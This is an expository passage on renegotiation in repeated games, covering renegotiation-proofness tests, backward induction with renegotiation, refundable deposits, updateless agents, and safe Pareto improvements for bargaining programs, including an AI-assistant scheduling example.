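Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger test, in which players may switch to any WRP equilibrium of the game. A WRP equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if none of its continuations is worse for both players than some other WRP equilibrium. Permanent defection fails this test when δ is at least 1/3, because the repentance equilibrium is then available. The repentance equilibrium passes because no feasible payoffs are better for both players than those from any of its continuations.

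In the duopoly with price 2 − X, the stronger test rules out punishments that waste profit. The earlier punishment, in which the injured firm produces 4/3 for one round, lowers the firms' joint profit in that round from 1 to 8/9. If they otherwise split the profit equally and δ = 0.9, the offender averages 0.45 from the start of the punishment and the injured firm averages 0.539. Both would switch to another WRP equilibrium that gives them 0.455 and 0.545.

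Punishment avoids waste only if the injured firm produces 1 and the offender produces nothing. An offender who resists can then earn 1/4 by producing 1/2, so the agreement must give each firm more than 1/4 of the full profit, rather than the 1/9 required by weak renegotiation-proofness. The stronger test also requires more patience. With equal shares and one round of punishment, an offender gives up that 1/4 only if δ is at least 1/2, compared with 2/9 under the weak test.

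Some wasteful punishments survive renegotiation. In the advertising game, punishing with dirty advertising wastes profit but gives the injured firm 2 per round. No WRP equilibrium gives a firm more, so the injured firm has no better one to switch to.

When patient firms compete on price, no SRP equilibrium exists. A punisher has to draw its price at random, and a price below the monopoly level wastes profit. Whichever agreement the firms choose, some other WRP equilibrium would give both of them more during a punishment. That other equilibrium is open to the same objection, so it is a doubtful reason to reject the first. Farrell and Maskin concede that, for this reason, their test may be too demanding.

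Side payments can ensure that strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibria exist. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, prove this for patient players who can each pay more than three times the largest stage-game payoff in every round. A single fine would not be enough, because it would have to grow without limit as the discount factor δ approached 1. The punishments in their proof therefore combine fines with unfavourable actions over several rounds.

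### Consistent sets and cycles

Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, deal with the existence problem differently. They compare sets of equilibria that each pass the weak test. One set directly dominates another if some equilibrium in the first is better for both players than some equilibrium in the second. It indirectly dominates the other if a chain of direct dominations links the first to the second. A set is consistent if it dominates every set that dominates it, and at least one consistent set always exists.

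Players tempted to leave a consistent set can see that the alternative is open to the same kind of objection. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this would always deter them, especially if the alternative is also consistent.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bernheim and Ray found that for some intermediate discount factors, only cyclic behaviour is consistent. Cycles can be attractive, for example, in a variant of the game where defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 3 and δ is 0.4. The players cannot both cooperate even once, because each would need an average of at least 3 afterward to resist cheating, and they cannot both get that much. But they can take turns defecting while the other cooperates. The player whose turn it is to cooperate averages 0.43, and the other 2.57. A player who refuses to cooperate gets 0 and has to take the same turn in the next round, and so does better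 by cooperating immediately.

Debraj Ray describes a further problem in his lecture notes. Suppose a stage game has two equilibria, with payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1). Playing either forever is WRP, and so is the set containing both. But if the players expect to choose from this set tomorrow, they can plan to alternate between the equilibria and threaten a cheater with the one less favourable to him. That threat may support an outcome today that is better for both players than anything in the set. They would then have a reason to leave the set, even though nothing in it is better for both than anything else in it.

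### What the new agreement would need

In Pearce's account, players foresee that if they call off one punishment, they will call off the next one too. As Farrell and Maskin describe the test, players abandon a punishment only for an agreement whose own worst continuation would be better for both players than the punishment.

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma use only punishments that treat them alike. After a defection, both defect for one round and then cooperate again. A player who cheats gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so the threat works if δ is at least 1/2. From the start of the punishment, each player averages 2δ, or 1.8 when δ is 0.9. Both would like to skip the punishment round, but unless they randomize, they cannot sustain cooperation with a milder symmetric threat. Grim trigger fails this test of whether a milder threat would work, because its punishment gives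 each player 0 when a punishment that gives each 1.8 would be enough.

Firms can soften the threat further by making cheating less tempting. At δ = 0.9, the symmetric equilibrium with the mildest worst punishment has each firm produce 14/27 (about 0.519), instead of the 1/2 it would produce under full collusion. If one firm cheats, both produce the one-shot output of 2/3 for one round. Neither firm's average payoff ever falls below 0.4938. Full collusion would require a slightly lower floor of 0.4931.

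Each firm gives up about 0.14 per cent of its collusive profit in this way, and about 2 per cent at δ = 0.6. Pearce proved in general that the loss from his form of renegotiation-proofness goes to zero as δ approaches 1.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, base a similar test on equal bargaining power. In a 1989 version of the paper, they argue that players in a symmetric game presumably have the same bargaining power, whatever its source. A player can object to a continuation if some other self-enforcing agreement would leave no player that badly off after any history. A consistent bargaining equilibrium is one that survives all such objections. Under modest assumptions and with perfect monitoring, these equilibria treat the players alike after every history.

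This test reverses the verdict on repentance. At δ = 0.9, a repenting offender averages 1.7. The offender can object that one round of mutual defection would also deter cheating and would never leave anyone below 1.8. The injured party prefers repentance, which pays 2.1, but under this test that preference does not settle the matter. The following table compares the tests for δ = 0.9 and players who do not randomize:

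| Equilibrium | Lowest average for either player | WRP | SRP | Equal bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Grim trigger | 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One round of mutual defection | 1.8 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Repentance | 1.7 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In Farrell and Maskin's theory, the victim of a defection can veto a pardon, even if a milder punishment would have been enough to deter defection. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti instead let the offender object to a punishment that is harsher than necessary, including when the extra harshness compensates the victim. Both theories allow cooperation in every round, so an observer could tell them apart only by what happens after a defection.

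### Norms that survive a pardon

The tests so far assume that an agreement loses its force once the players replace it. Peter DeMarzo, like Asheim, instead lets the original agreement survive as a social norm. In DeMarzo's theory, as Farrell and Maskin explain, a renegotiation works only if everyone still prefers the new plan after every later history.

Asheim's reason for an offender not to seek a pardon also keeps players from renegotiating a punishment of one round of mutual defection. Suppose δ is 0.9, and player 2 agrees to pardon player 1 but defects anyway, then insists on the norm, which prescribes cooperation from the next round on. Player 2 averages 2.1, more than the 2 from honouring the pardon. Player 1 averages 1.7, less than the 1.8 from accepting the punishment, and so has no reason to seek a pardon.

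The norm does not protect grim trigger from renegotiation. After a deviation, grim trigger would give both players a payoff of 0 forever, while a new agreement backed by repentance would give each at least 1.7 after any history, so neither would ever want to return to the norm.

DeMarzo found that in a class of two-player games, patient players can sustain all individually rational payoffs under his test. This restores the folk theorem for those games, but only if the old norm remains binding.

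*Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation* (Ramey and Watson, 1999) suggests where that force might come from. In its example, society calls a relationship "dysfunctional" after one partner has cheated the other, and "fine" again once both have made low effort for a round. The partners cooperate when their relationship is fine and make low effort when it is dysfunctional. They could ignore the label, but if they base their behaviour on it, no other plan is better for them under either label. They cannot declare their own relationship fine, so they have to go through the low-effort round first. If they kept their own record, they could reinterpret the past whenever it suited them.

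### Bargaining as a move in the game

Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, model who makes an offer and what happens if the other player refuses it, which none of these tests does. An earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, sets out a version in which every round begins with talks and the players can pay each other. If they agree, they choose the plan with the highest joint payoff and divide the gain over disagreement according to their bargaining power. If the talks fail, no money changes hands, and they follow a plan for disagreement until the next round's talks.

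The threat is what the players plan to do if they fail to agree. Suppose that player 1 has cheated in the prisoner's dilemma, and that the players have equal bargaining power. Without an agreement, player 1 has to cooperate while player 2 defects, which gives them a joint payoff of 2 instead of 4. They avoid this loss by agreeing to cooperate at once, with player 1 paying compensation to player 2.

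What player 1 gives up in a deal depends on what would happen without one. Player 1 could refuse to cooperate, get 0 in that round and face the same punishment in the next. The harshest plan that player 1 would still follow leaves player 1 exactly as well off as refusing. An agreement saves the players a total of 2, and player 1 gets half of it. Player 1 therefore averages 0 + 1 = 1 per round, and player 2 averages 3.

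A player who cheats gains 1 immediately but lowers their later average payoff from 2 to 1, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/2. A δ of 1/3 was enough under repentance without bargaining. Bargaining power makes cooperation harder here because it also protects the offender.

Miller and Watson assume that play after a breakdown does not depend on how the talks failed. The players therefore cannot punish someone for making an unwelcome offer or reward someone for refusing one. Equilibria that satisfy this assumption exist at every δ, and all give the players the same total payoff. The players can generally sustain a good agreement only if they would play poorly after a breakdown.

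In *Contestable Norms*, Safronov and Strulovici (2018) drop the assumption about breakdowns. After some rounds, one player gets a chance to propose a new equilibrium. If the other player accepts, they play it, and if the other refuses, their future play can depend on who proposed it.

Suppose the players are in an equilibrium that gives each an average payoff of 1, and player 1 could propose cooperation, which would give each 2. Under the norm, refusing might lead to a continuation that gives player 2 an average of 2.5 and player 1 only 0.5. Player 2 would then refuse, and player 1 foresees this and never makes the proposal. The same threat can deter a proposal to pardon an offender, even when the punishment hurts both players.

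How much inefficiency can persist depends on how much the players' interests conflict. Safronov and Strulovici show that when players are very patient and proposals very frequent, each player must get at least their payoff from the other's favourite individually rational outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma and the quantity-setting duopoly, this minimum is 0, so the possibility of renegotiation rules out almost nothing. If both players have the same favourite outcome, only that outcome survives.

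In Miller and Watson's theory, unlimited payments help the players reach an efficient agreement, but in Safronov and Strulovici's, payments can create a conflict between players who previously had none, because the norm can require a proposer to pay a fine to whoever refuses the proposal.

In the pair's later model, every renegotiation restores efficient cooperation. Safronov reports that the model gives a nearly unique prediction for price-setting cartels, with each firm's payoff proportional to its gain from cheating. A firm might therefore cut its costs to strengthen its bargaining position. In a joint project, lower costs weaken a participant's position because they reduce the gain from not contributing. The model adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where players do not need inefficient punishments.

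### Three or more players

With two players, either can stop a renegotiation by refusing it. Extending this rule to three players would let any of them block a change, but two might make a deal without the third. For example, if firm 1 cheats a cartel and firms 2 and 3 are meant to punish it, firm 3 may insist on the punishment because it expects a reward, while firm 2 privately agrees with firm 1 to make the punishment milder. Farrell and Maskin say that their results extend to larger groups but doubt that their tests are appropriate for them, and Baliga and Evans consider only two players for the same reason.

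It is hard to say which of these private deals are credible, because firm 3 might offer firm 2 a better deal, and firm 1 might respond with another. In a game with a last round, one can work out which deals would hold at the end and reason backwards, but an infinitely repeated game has no last round to start from.

Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, solve a related problem. In their perfect coalitional equilibrium, no group can make all its members better off by jointly deviating, given how everyone will play afterward. In one example, three people decide each month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella share, but Bella would get 3 instead of 2 by sharing with Carol, who would also gain. If Bella and Carol do this, Ann and Carol share from the next month on, and Bella gets only 1. Bella therefore refuses if

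(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 ≤ 2,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

A threat can stop two players from deviating together by deterring just one of them. Ali and Liu prove that if no two players have equivalent payoffs, patient players can sustain essentially every outcome the ordinary folk theorem allows. Punishments that treat everyone alike typically fail, because they give a group's members a shared interest in escaping them. Secret payments cause a similar problem, because they align the interests of a group that can share its gains without outsiders noticing, which makes the group hard to divide.

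However, Ali and Liu's groups can change only what they do now. They cannot persuade each other to expect different play later, which is what renegotiation involves. Safronov and Strulovici let larger groups change the plan for later play by voting on proposals. Some norms always survive if acceptance must be unanimous, but in some games none survives under simple majority rule, because some majority can always overturn the norm in place. Their model excludes private deals, since it assumes that the whole group hears each proposal.

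### What the choice turns on

All these theories can start from the same payoffs and discount factor, so the choice between them depends on other facts about the players, such as whether they can cancel the old agreement. If outsiders keep it in force, a punishment that hurts both players is more credible.

If the players can cancel the agreement, it matters whether an injured party can hold out for compensation or an offender can insist on the mildest punishment that works. Goldlücke and Kranz, in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Holdup*, assume that new negotiations occur with some probability in each round and disregard earlier informal agreements, so a victim cannot rely on an old promise of compensation once new talks begin. Players can try to end a costly punishment at little risk if a rejected peace offer brings no penalty, but if others treat the offer as weakness or betrayal,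 both sides may continue a punishment that each would prefer to stop.

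## Games with a known last round

The threats described so far all depend on future rounds. In a finitely repeated game, the players know from the start which round is last. Two firms working on a joint project with a fixed deadline are in this position if they don't expect to deal with each other again.

### How cooperation unravels

Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. In round 100, each gains 1 by defecting, and the other has no later round in which to respond. Both therefore defect, whatever has happened before. In round 99, they know they will both defect in round 100 no matter what they do now. Defecting now will not be punished later, so they defect in round 99 too. The same argument applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1.

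Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It shows that mutual defection in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, so each player gets a total of 0 instead of 200. Patience does not help, because the result holds even if the players do not discount future payoffs.

To deter cheating, a player who complies must face a better future than one who cheats. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, only one future is credible, so players cannot sustain cooperation. The same is true of the finitely repeated duopoly, whose only one-shot equilibrium has each firm produce 2/3. In a two-round duopoly, a firm could threaten to flood the market in round two if its rival cheats in round one. The rival would gain 1/16 by cheating and then lose 4/9 in round two, so collusion in round one is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because the firm would not want to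 carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, even empty threats fail, because mutual defection already holds both players to their minmax payoffs.

The unravelling depends on players taking every gain, however small. If both follow grim trigger for 100 rounds, the best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which raises a player's average payoff from 2 to 2.01. Roy Radner showed in 1980 that cooperation can survive if players ignore such small gains.

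Ariel Rubinstein has argued that people generally perceive even short games with a known end as infinite. Benoît and Krishna find this implausible for players who are otherwise rational. They add that the infinite model gives little reason to expect the change in behaviour that observers typically see near the end.

### Several equilibria make threats possible again

The unravelling stops if the stage game has several equilibria, because the players can then make their choice among them in the last round depend on what happened earlier. Debraj Ray's lecture notes give this example:

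| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing A is the cooperative outcome, but each could then get 5 by switching to B. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing C. (There is also an equilibrium in which the players randomize between B and C and average 3/4 each.)

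Suppose the players meet twice and do not discount future payoffs. They agree to choose A in round one, then B in round two if nobody has cheated and C if somebody has. A player who complies gets 4 + 3 = 7, and one who cheats gets 5 + 1 = 6. Cheating raises the first-round payoff by 1 but lowers the second-round payoff by 2, so the threat deters cheating. The threat is also credible, since a player who expects the other to choose C does best by choosing C.

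In a game of 100 rounds, the players can cooperate 99 times and choose B in the last round, for an average payoff of 3.99 per round. If anyone cheats, all the players choose C in every remaining round.

Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games with a known last round. If every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, any feasible and individually rational payoffs are approximately the average payoffs of some subgame perfect equilibrium when the game is long enough.

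The players set aside a final phase in which they play only stage-game equilibria. If someone cheats shortly before this phase, they switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. In the example, the cheater then loses 2 in each round of the final phase. Cheating in a single round gains at most 5, so three rounds are enough to deter it. Earlier in the game, the players have time for ordinary punishments, such as minmaxing the offender and rewarding the punishers. The final phase has a fixed length, so it hardly affects average payoffs in a long game.

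Smith's 1995 theorem relaxes the condition. Only one player needs to have two equilibrium payoffs at first. The others can threaten that player with the lower payoff to make them act against their own immediate interest. This may create two possible payoffs for a second player, and so on until there is a threat against every player.

### Renegotiating before the last round

Suppose the players in the two-round example can talk again before round two. If one of them has cheated, they are supposed to choose C and get 1 each, but both would rather choose B and get 3. Nothing that happened in round one prevents this, so they will choose B whatever happened. A player who foresees this expects 5 + 3 = 8 from cheating and 7 from complying. Both would therefore cheat, so they cannot cooperate in round one. The best they can do is choose B in both rounds, for a total of 6 each.

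Adding more rounds does not help. The players now have only one credible plan for the last round, so they cannot threaten anyone in the round before. Their best plan for the last two rounds is therefore to choose B both times, which again leaves them without a threat in the round before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they average 3 however long the game is.

The result changes if the two equilibria favour different players. Suppose that player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1 when both choose B, that these payoffs are swapped when both choose C, and that all the other payoffs stay the same. If nobody cheats in round one, the players toss a coin that both can see to decide which equilibrium to play, so each expects a payoff of 2.5. If one player cheats, both play the equilibrium that favours the other player.

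Complying is then worth 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and cheating is worth 5 + 1 = 6. After cheating, the offender would prefer to toss the coin, but the injured party would refuse, because it gets 4 from the punishment and only 2.5 on average from the coin toss. As with the repentance punishment, the threat survives renegotiation because the injured party gains from the punishment.

The coin toss gives both players something to lose. If they had agreed in advance to play player 1's preferred equilibrium in round two, player 2 would get 1 in that round whatever happened in round one, and so would have no reason to cooperate in round one.

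In a longer version of this game, the players can cooperate in every round but the last. Suppose *k* rounds remain after one player cheats. The injured player could get 4*k* if both played its favourite equilibrium in every remaining round, so it can reject any plan that gives it less. The two players' payoffs add up to at most 8 in each round before the last and 5 in the last, so the offender gets at most 4*k* − 3. It would have expected 4*k* − 1.5 if it had not cheated. Cheating therefore gains the offender only 1 and reduces its later payoffs by at least 1.5.

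### Working backwards with renegotiation

With a known last round, one can work backwards to find which plans survive renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin credit Benoît and Krishna with using the natural recursive definition, which Ray's notes set out as follows:

1. For the last round, keep the stage-game equilibria that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates.
2. For the last two rounds, consider every plan in which the players choose some actions now, continue with one of the equilibria kept in step 1, and cannot gain by deviating. The punishments must also come from the equilibria kept in step 1. Discard any plan that another such plan Pareto-dominates.
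3. Repeat this for the last three rounds, using only the plans kept in step 2, and so on back to the start.

If the procedure discarded no plans, it would produce all the subgame perfect equilibria. Players cannot use a discarded plan as a threat in earlier rounds.

Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that as the game gets longer, the average payoffs of the surviving plans approach either a single point or a connected set of Pareto-efficient payoffs. The two examples above illustrate both possibilities. When one equilibrium is better for both players, they always average 3 each, although 4 each was possible. When the equilibria favour different players, their average payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the efficient 4 each.

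Farrell and Maskin describe the efficient case as generic, which normally means it holds for almost all games. That seems too strong, because in the prisoner's dilemma and in the example with payoffs of 3 and 1, the players remain at an inefficient point even if all the payoffs change slightly.

### Cooperation that breaks down periodically

Ray's notes also describe a loan game in which renegotiation makes cooperation rise and fall. In each round, a lender offers a loan at a fixed interest rate and decides which of two projects the borrower may spend it on. The projects are equally good for the lender, but one earns the borrower more. The other can absorb only a limited amount of money. A borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty.

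Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and the penalty is 110. After interest, the better project earns the borrower 65 per cent and the worse one 10 per cent. The worse project can absorb at most 160. Working back from the end without discounting gives these loans:

- **Last round.** The borrower repays only if the debt is no more than the penalty of 110, so the lender can safely lend 100.
- **One round earlier.** The lender can also threaten to require the worse project in the last round, which would cost the borrower 55 per cent of 100. The borrower will now repay up to 165, so the loan can be 150.
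- **Two rounds earlier.** The lender can threaten to require the worse project for the loan of 150, at a cost to the borrower of 82.5. The loan can now be 175.
- **Three rounds earlier.** The lender has no credible threat about the next round's project, and the loan falls back to 100.

The threat to use the worse project survives renegotiation only while the lender gets the same from either project. A loan of 175 is too large for the worse project. To use that project, the lender would have to cut the loan to 160, which would leave both sides worse off. They would renegotiate instead, so the threat doesn't deter the borrower. In a game of six rounds, the loans are therefore 175, 150, 100, 175, 150 and 100.

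Ray's notes call these falls "periodic breakdowns" of cooperation. They happen even though nobody defaults, because the large loan that benefits both sides in one round removes the threat they needed in the round before. *LSE's Variations on Repeated Games*, a handout with the same example, compares this to the paradoxes of individual rationality, since agreeing on the best available plan in every round leads to a worse result overall.

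Such cycles do not occur in every loan game. With these returns and this penalty, the loan would never exceed 200, so if the worse project could use that much, the lender would always have a threat.

### Refundable deposits

When the stage game has only one equilibrium, the players need a threat from outside that game. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, propose that the players create one with their own money. After each round, every player may place a set sum with a neutral intermediary, who returns the money at the end of the game. The first player to break the agreement, either by choosing the wrong action or by withholding a deposit, gets nothing back. Once someone breaks it, the players stop making deposits and play the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for the offender.

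For example, suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma for two rounds, δ is 0.9, and each player deposits 1 after cooperating in round one. In round two, a player who cooperates gets 2 plus the returned deposit, for a total of 3. A defector would also get 3, so neither player gains by defecting and both are willing to cooperate.

The players are also willing to pay the deposit. A player who pays gives up 1 and gets 3 in the next round, which is worth 2.7 now. A player who keeps the money gets 0 in the next round, because both then defect. From the start of the game, complying is worth 2 − 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, compared with 3 from cheating immediately. The deposit costs each player only 0.1, because they wait a round to get it back.

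Two rounds are enough when δ is at least 2/3, and three when δ is at least 1/2. Less patient players need more rounds, and if δ is 1/3 or less, no number of rounds is enough. Salizzoni and colleagues show that the stake can never be smaller than the temptation in the last round, which is 1 in this game.

They also prove a more general theorem. If patient players can make deposits and the game is long enough, the players can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their worst stage-game equilibrium. They can build up the stake from many small deposits. The total grows with the number of rounds, while the discounted cost of the deposits stays small. Later deposits cost less because the intermediary holds them for a shorter time, but players must deposit enough before the last rounds to remove the temptation to cheat.

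The scheme requires commitment from the intermediary but not from the players. The intermediary must observe everyone's actions and deposits, keep the money safe and follow a refund rule fixed before the game begins. A court enforcing a contract would also have to find out who had cheated, but it would then have to collect the penalty, whereas the intermediary already has the money and only needs to keep it.

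The fixed rule also prevents the players from returning to cooperation after an offence in the prisoner's dilemma. An offender will get no deposit back, and so will defect in the last round whatever the injured party does. Cooperation then unravels in all the remaining rounds, so the injured party has no reason to grant a pardon.

This works only if the players cannot persuade the intermediary to change the rule. Salizzoni and colleagues leave open who should receive a forfeited deposit. If the intermediary keeps it, the offender and the injured party could both gain by asking for it back and sharing it, so the intermediary would have to refuse a request that all the players support. If the injured party receives it, that player has a reason to oppose a refund.

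## Whether agents who choose policies in advance would renegotiate

The intermediary who holds the deposits follows a rule fixed before the game begins. Players who could hold themselves to a rule in the same way would not need an intermediary. They could decide at the start to refuse all pardons, but they might not want to.

### Plans that a person later abandons

One person can face a similar problem alone. Suppose she gives every later day half the weight of the present day. Tomorrow she could do a tedious job that lowers her utility by 4 that day and raises it by 6 the day after. Today she values the job at ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, so she plans to do it. The next day she values it at ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, so she puts it off. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, because she drops the plan without having learned anything new. A constant discount factor δ does not cause this problem, since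 the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they come closer.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed such conflicts in the 1950s. According to *Repeated games with present biased preferences* (2007), he advised people who cannot bind their future selves to choose the best plan they will actually follow.

This bias also weakens threats between players. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma halve the weight of all later rounds, grim trigger deters cheating only when δ is at least 1/2, rather than at least 1/3. *Repeated games with present biased preferences* shows more generally that unbiased players with some smaller δ could reach any payoffs that such players can reach.

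### The same failure in a group

A group can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. Under grim trigger, both players want the threat of permanent defection before an offence and want to drop it afterward, although neither's preferences have changed.

Bernheim and Ray describe renegotiation as a problem of collective dynamic consistency. They require that an equilibrium never prescribe anything the players would jointly want to renegotiate. Any alternative the players might switch to must itself survive later deviations and renegotiation. This applies Strotz's advice to a group, which should choose the best plan among those it will still want to follow.

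Following this advice does not reduce payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because repentance also sustains full cooperation there. In the two-round game whose equilibria have payoffs of 3 and 1, it lowers each player's total from 7 to 6.

Asheim (1997) treats both problems with a single concept in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*. He argues that even one person's consistent planning requires a stricter test than subgame perfection.

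### Agents that keep to a policy

An updateless agent avoids dynamic inconsistency differently, by carrying out the policy that looked best in advance even when what it has since learned makes another act look better. In a standard thought experiment, a fair coin is tossed. If it lands tails, the agent chooses whether to pay 100. If it lands heads, the agent receives 1,000, but only if a reliable predictor expects that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = 450. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses 100, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

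Such an agent can still respond to what it learns, because its policy can prescribe different acts after different histories, as grim trigger does. But it does not choose a new policy when the old one prescribes something unpleasant. Some theorists argue that updateless agents therefore don't need commitments. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a Center on Long-Term Risk research plan about conflict between AI systems, DiGiovanni instead treats the decision to be updateless as itself a commitment.

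Whether updateless agents would renegotiate depends on who chooses the policy. If two players choose one joint policy and always carry it out, they will not renegotiate. They do not need punishments either, because the policy can be for both to cooperate, as in a binding contract. Punishments matter if the players can keep to a joint plan but each can still cheat alone. They could then use any subgame perfect equilibrium, including the one that gives each player 7 in the two-round game.

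When two agents each choose their own policy, neither can decide for both, so a policy of refusing pardons has to be a best reply to the other agent's policy. It is a best reply to a policy that also refuses them, since a player who cooperates alone gets −1. But if the other agent's policy is to offer a return to cooperation after an offence and to keep cooperating as long as its partner does, accepting brings 2 in every round, while refusing brings 0. Refusing is then worthwhile only if it influences which policy the other agent chooses in the first place.

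### When defections happen by accident

If nobody ever defects, the punishment in a policy lowers no one's payoff, however harsh it is. It can lower payoffs if agents sometimes defect by accident. The following calculation is a made-up illustration, not a published result.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, each player who means to cooperate defects by accident with probability 0.01 in each round, independently of the other. Players who mean to defect always succeed. Everyone sees the actions but not the intentions, so the players must punish accidents like any other defection.

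A round in which both mean to cooperate is worth 1.98 to each player on average. A player's own accident brings that player 1, and the other's accident costs 3, so the average is 2 + 0.01 − 0.03. Both avoid accidents with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, and under grim trigger cooperation continues only if they do. With δ = 0.9, the average payoff *V* therefore satisfies

*V* = 0.1 × 1.98 + 0.9 × 0.9801 × *V*,

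which gives *V* ≈ 1.68.

Under the repentance punishment, which normally lasts only one round, an accident costs much less. An offender who defects by accident while repenting has to repent again. If both players defect by accident in the same round of cooperation, suppose that they ignore it. Let *O* and *I* be the offender's and the injured party's average payoffs from the start of the punishment. Then

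*V* = 0.1 × 1.98 + 0.9 × (0.9802*V* + 0.0099*O* + 0.0099*I*),

*O* = 0.1 × (−0.99) + 0.9 × (0.99*V* + 0.01*O*),

*I* = 0.1 × 2.97 + 0.9 × (0.99*V* + 0.01*I*).

The solution is *V* ≈ 1.96, *O* ≈ 1.66 and *I* ≈ 2.06. Neither player gains by departing from the plan, and the injured party still prefers the punishment to a pardon.

| Response to a defection | Average payoff, δ = 0.9 | Average payoff, δ = 0.99 |
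|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| One round of mutual defection | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Repentance | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| No punishment (not an equilibrium) | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Grim trigger is worse for more patient players, because an accident will almost certainly end cooperation at some point and patient players care more about the rounds that follow. So even two agents who would never renegotiate have a reason to choose repentance over grim trigger.

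Most of repentance's advantage over grim trigger comes from its shorter punishment. Punishing with one round of mutual defection does almost as well, although both players would prefer to skip it. Repentance does slightly better because the two players' total payoff is normally 2 in a round of repentance and zero in a round of mutual defection. The choice matters less when accidents are rarer. With one accident per thousand attempts to cooperate and δ = 0.9, grim trigger is worth 1.963 and repentance 1.996.

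### Programs that renegotiate

A result in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) seems to favour renegotiation even for agents who commit in advance. In the paper's model, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The players submit simultaneously and may be wrong about what the other will submit.

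Their main example is about two AI assistants who have to agree on a time for a meeting:

| | Player 2 chooses slot 1 | Player 2 chooses slot 2 | Player 2 chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each player is confident that the other will give way, each submits a program that accepts only that player's favourite slot. Both then get nothing, although each chose the best program given what they believed.

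A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program as its default. If the other program also renegotiates, it computes what the two defaults would do against each other. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the example, both could propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who delegate a game to representatives and cannot assign probabilities to how the representatives will play it. In another example, two enemies bargain as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

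DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by replacing an ordinary program with a renegotiating one that keeps the original as its default. If the two players' programs do not agree on an improvement, the player gets the same payoff as before, and if they do agree, the player gets at least as much. The no-agreement case assumes that renegotiation is not punished, meaning that a program that fails to reach an agreement with a renegotiating program treats it exactly as it would treat that program's default. The players must also prefer to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way.

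The players might still insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. The programs then choose from the outcomes that both accept. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, players are willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game this is 1, the payoff from giving way to the other player. In general, this approach cannot guarantee more, because some beliefs lead players to refuse anything better.

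### Pardons and deterrence

In the meeting game, the players get nothing because they misjudged each other, and nobody needs that outcome as a deterrent, unlike a punishment in a repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed payoff would be −1, which is what a player gets by cooperating with a defector. Any player can secure 0 alone, so the guarantee has no value there.

The result that players prefer to renegotiate can apply to a repeated game if programs choose whole strategies for it. It then compares two programs while holding fixed what a player believes about the other's program. A threat works only if the other player's choice depends on it. Another made-up example shows the difference. Player 2 chooses how to respond to a first defection, always answers a second one with permanent defection, and faces one of two opponents. One knows player 2's policy and chooses the best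 reply. The other always cheats in the first round, then cooperates if player 2's policy allows it. With δ = 0.9 and no accidents, player 2 gets these average payoffs:

| Player 2's response to a first defection | Opponent who replies to the policy | Opponent who always cheats once |
|---|---|---|
| Never pardon | 2 | −0.1 |
| Pardon for free | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pardon after one round of repentance | 2 | 1.79 |

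A free pardon is much better than refusing against an opponent who will cheat anyway, and the argument for renegotiating programs rests on this comparison. But an opponent who responds to the policy cheats only because the pardon is free. Refusing is better than a free pardon if fewer than one in seven opponents would cheat anyway.

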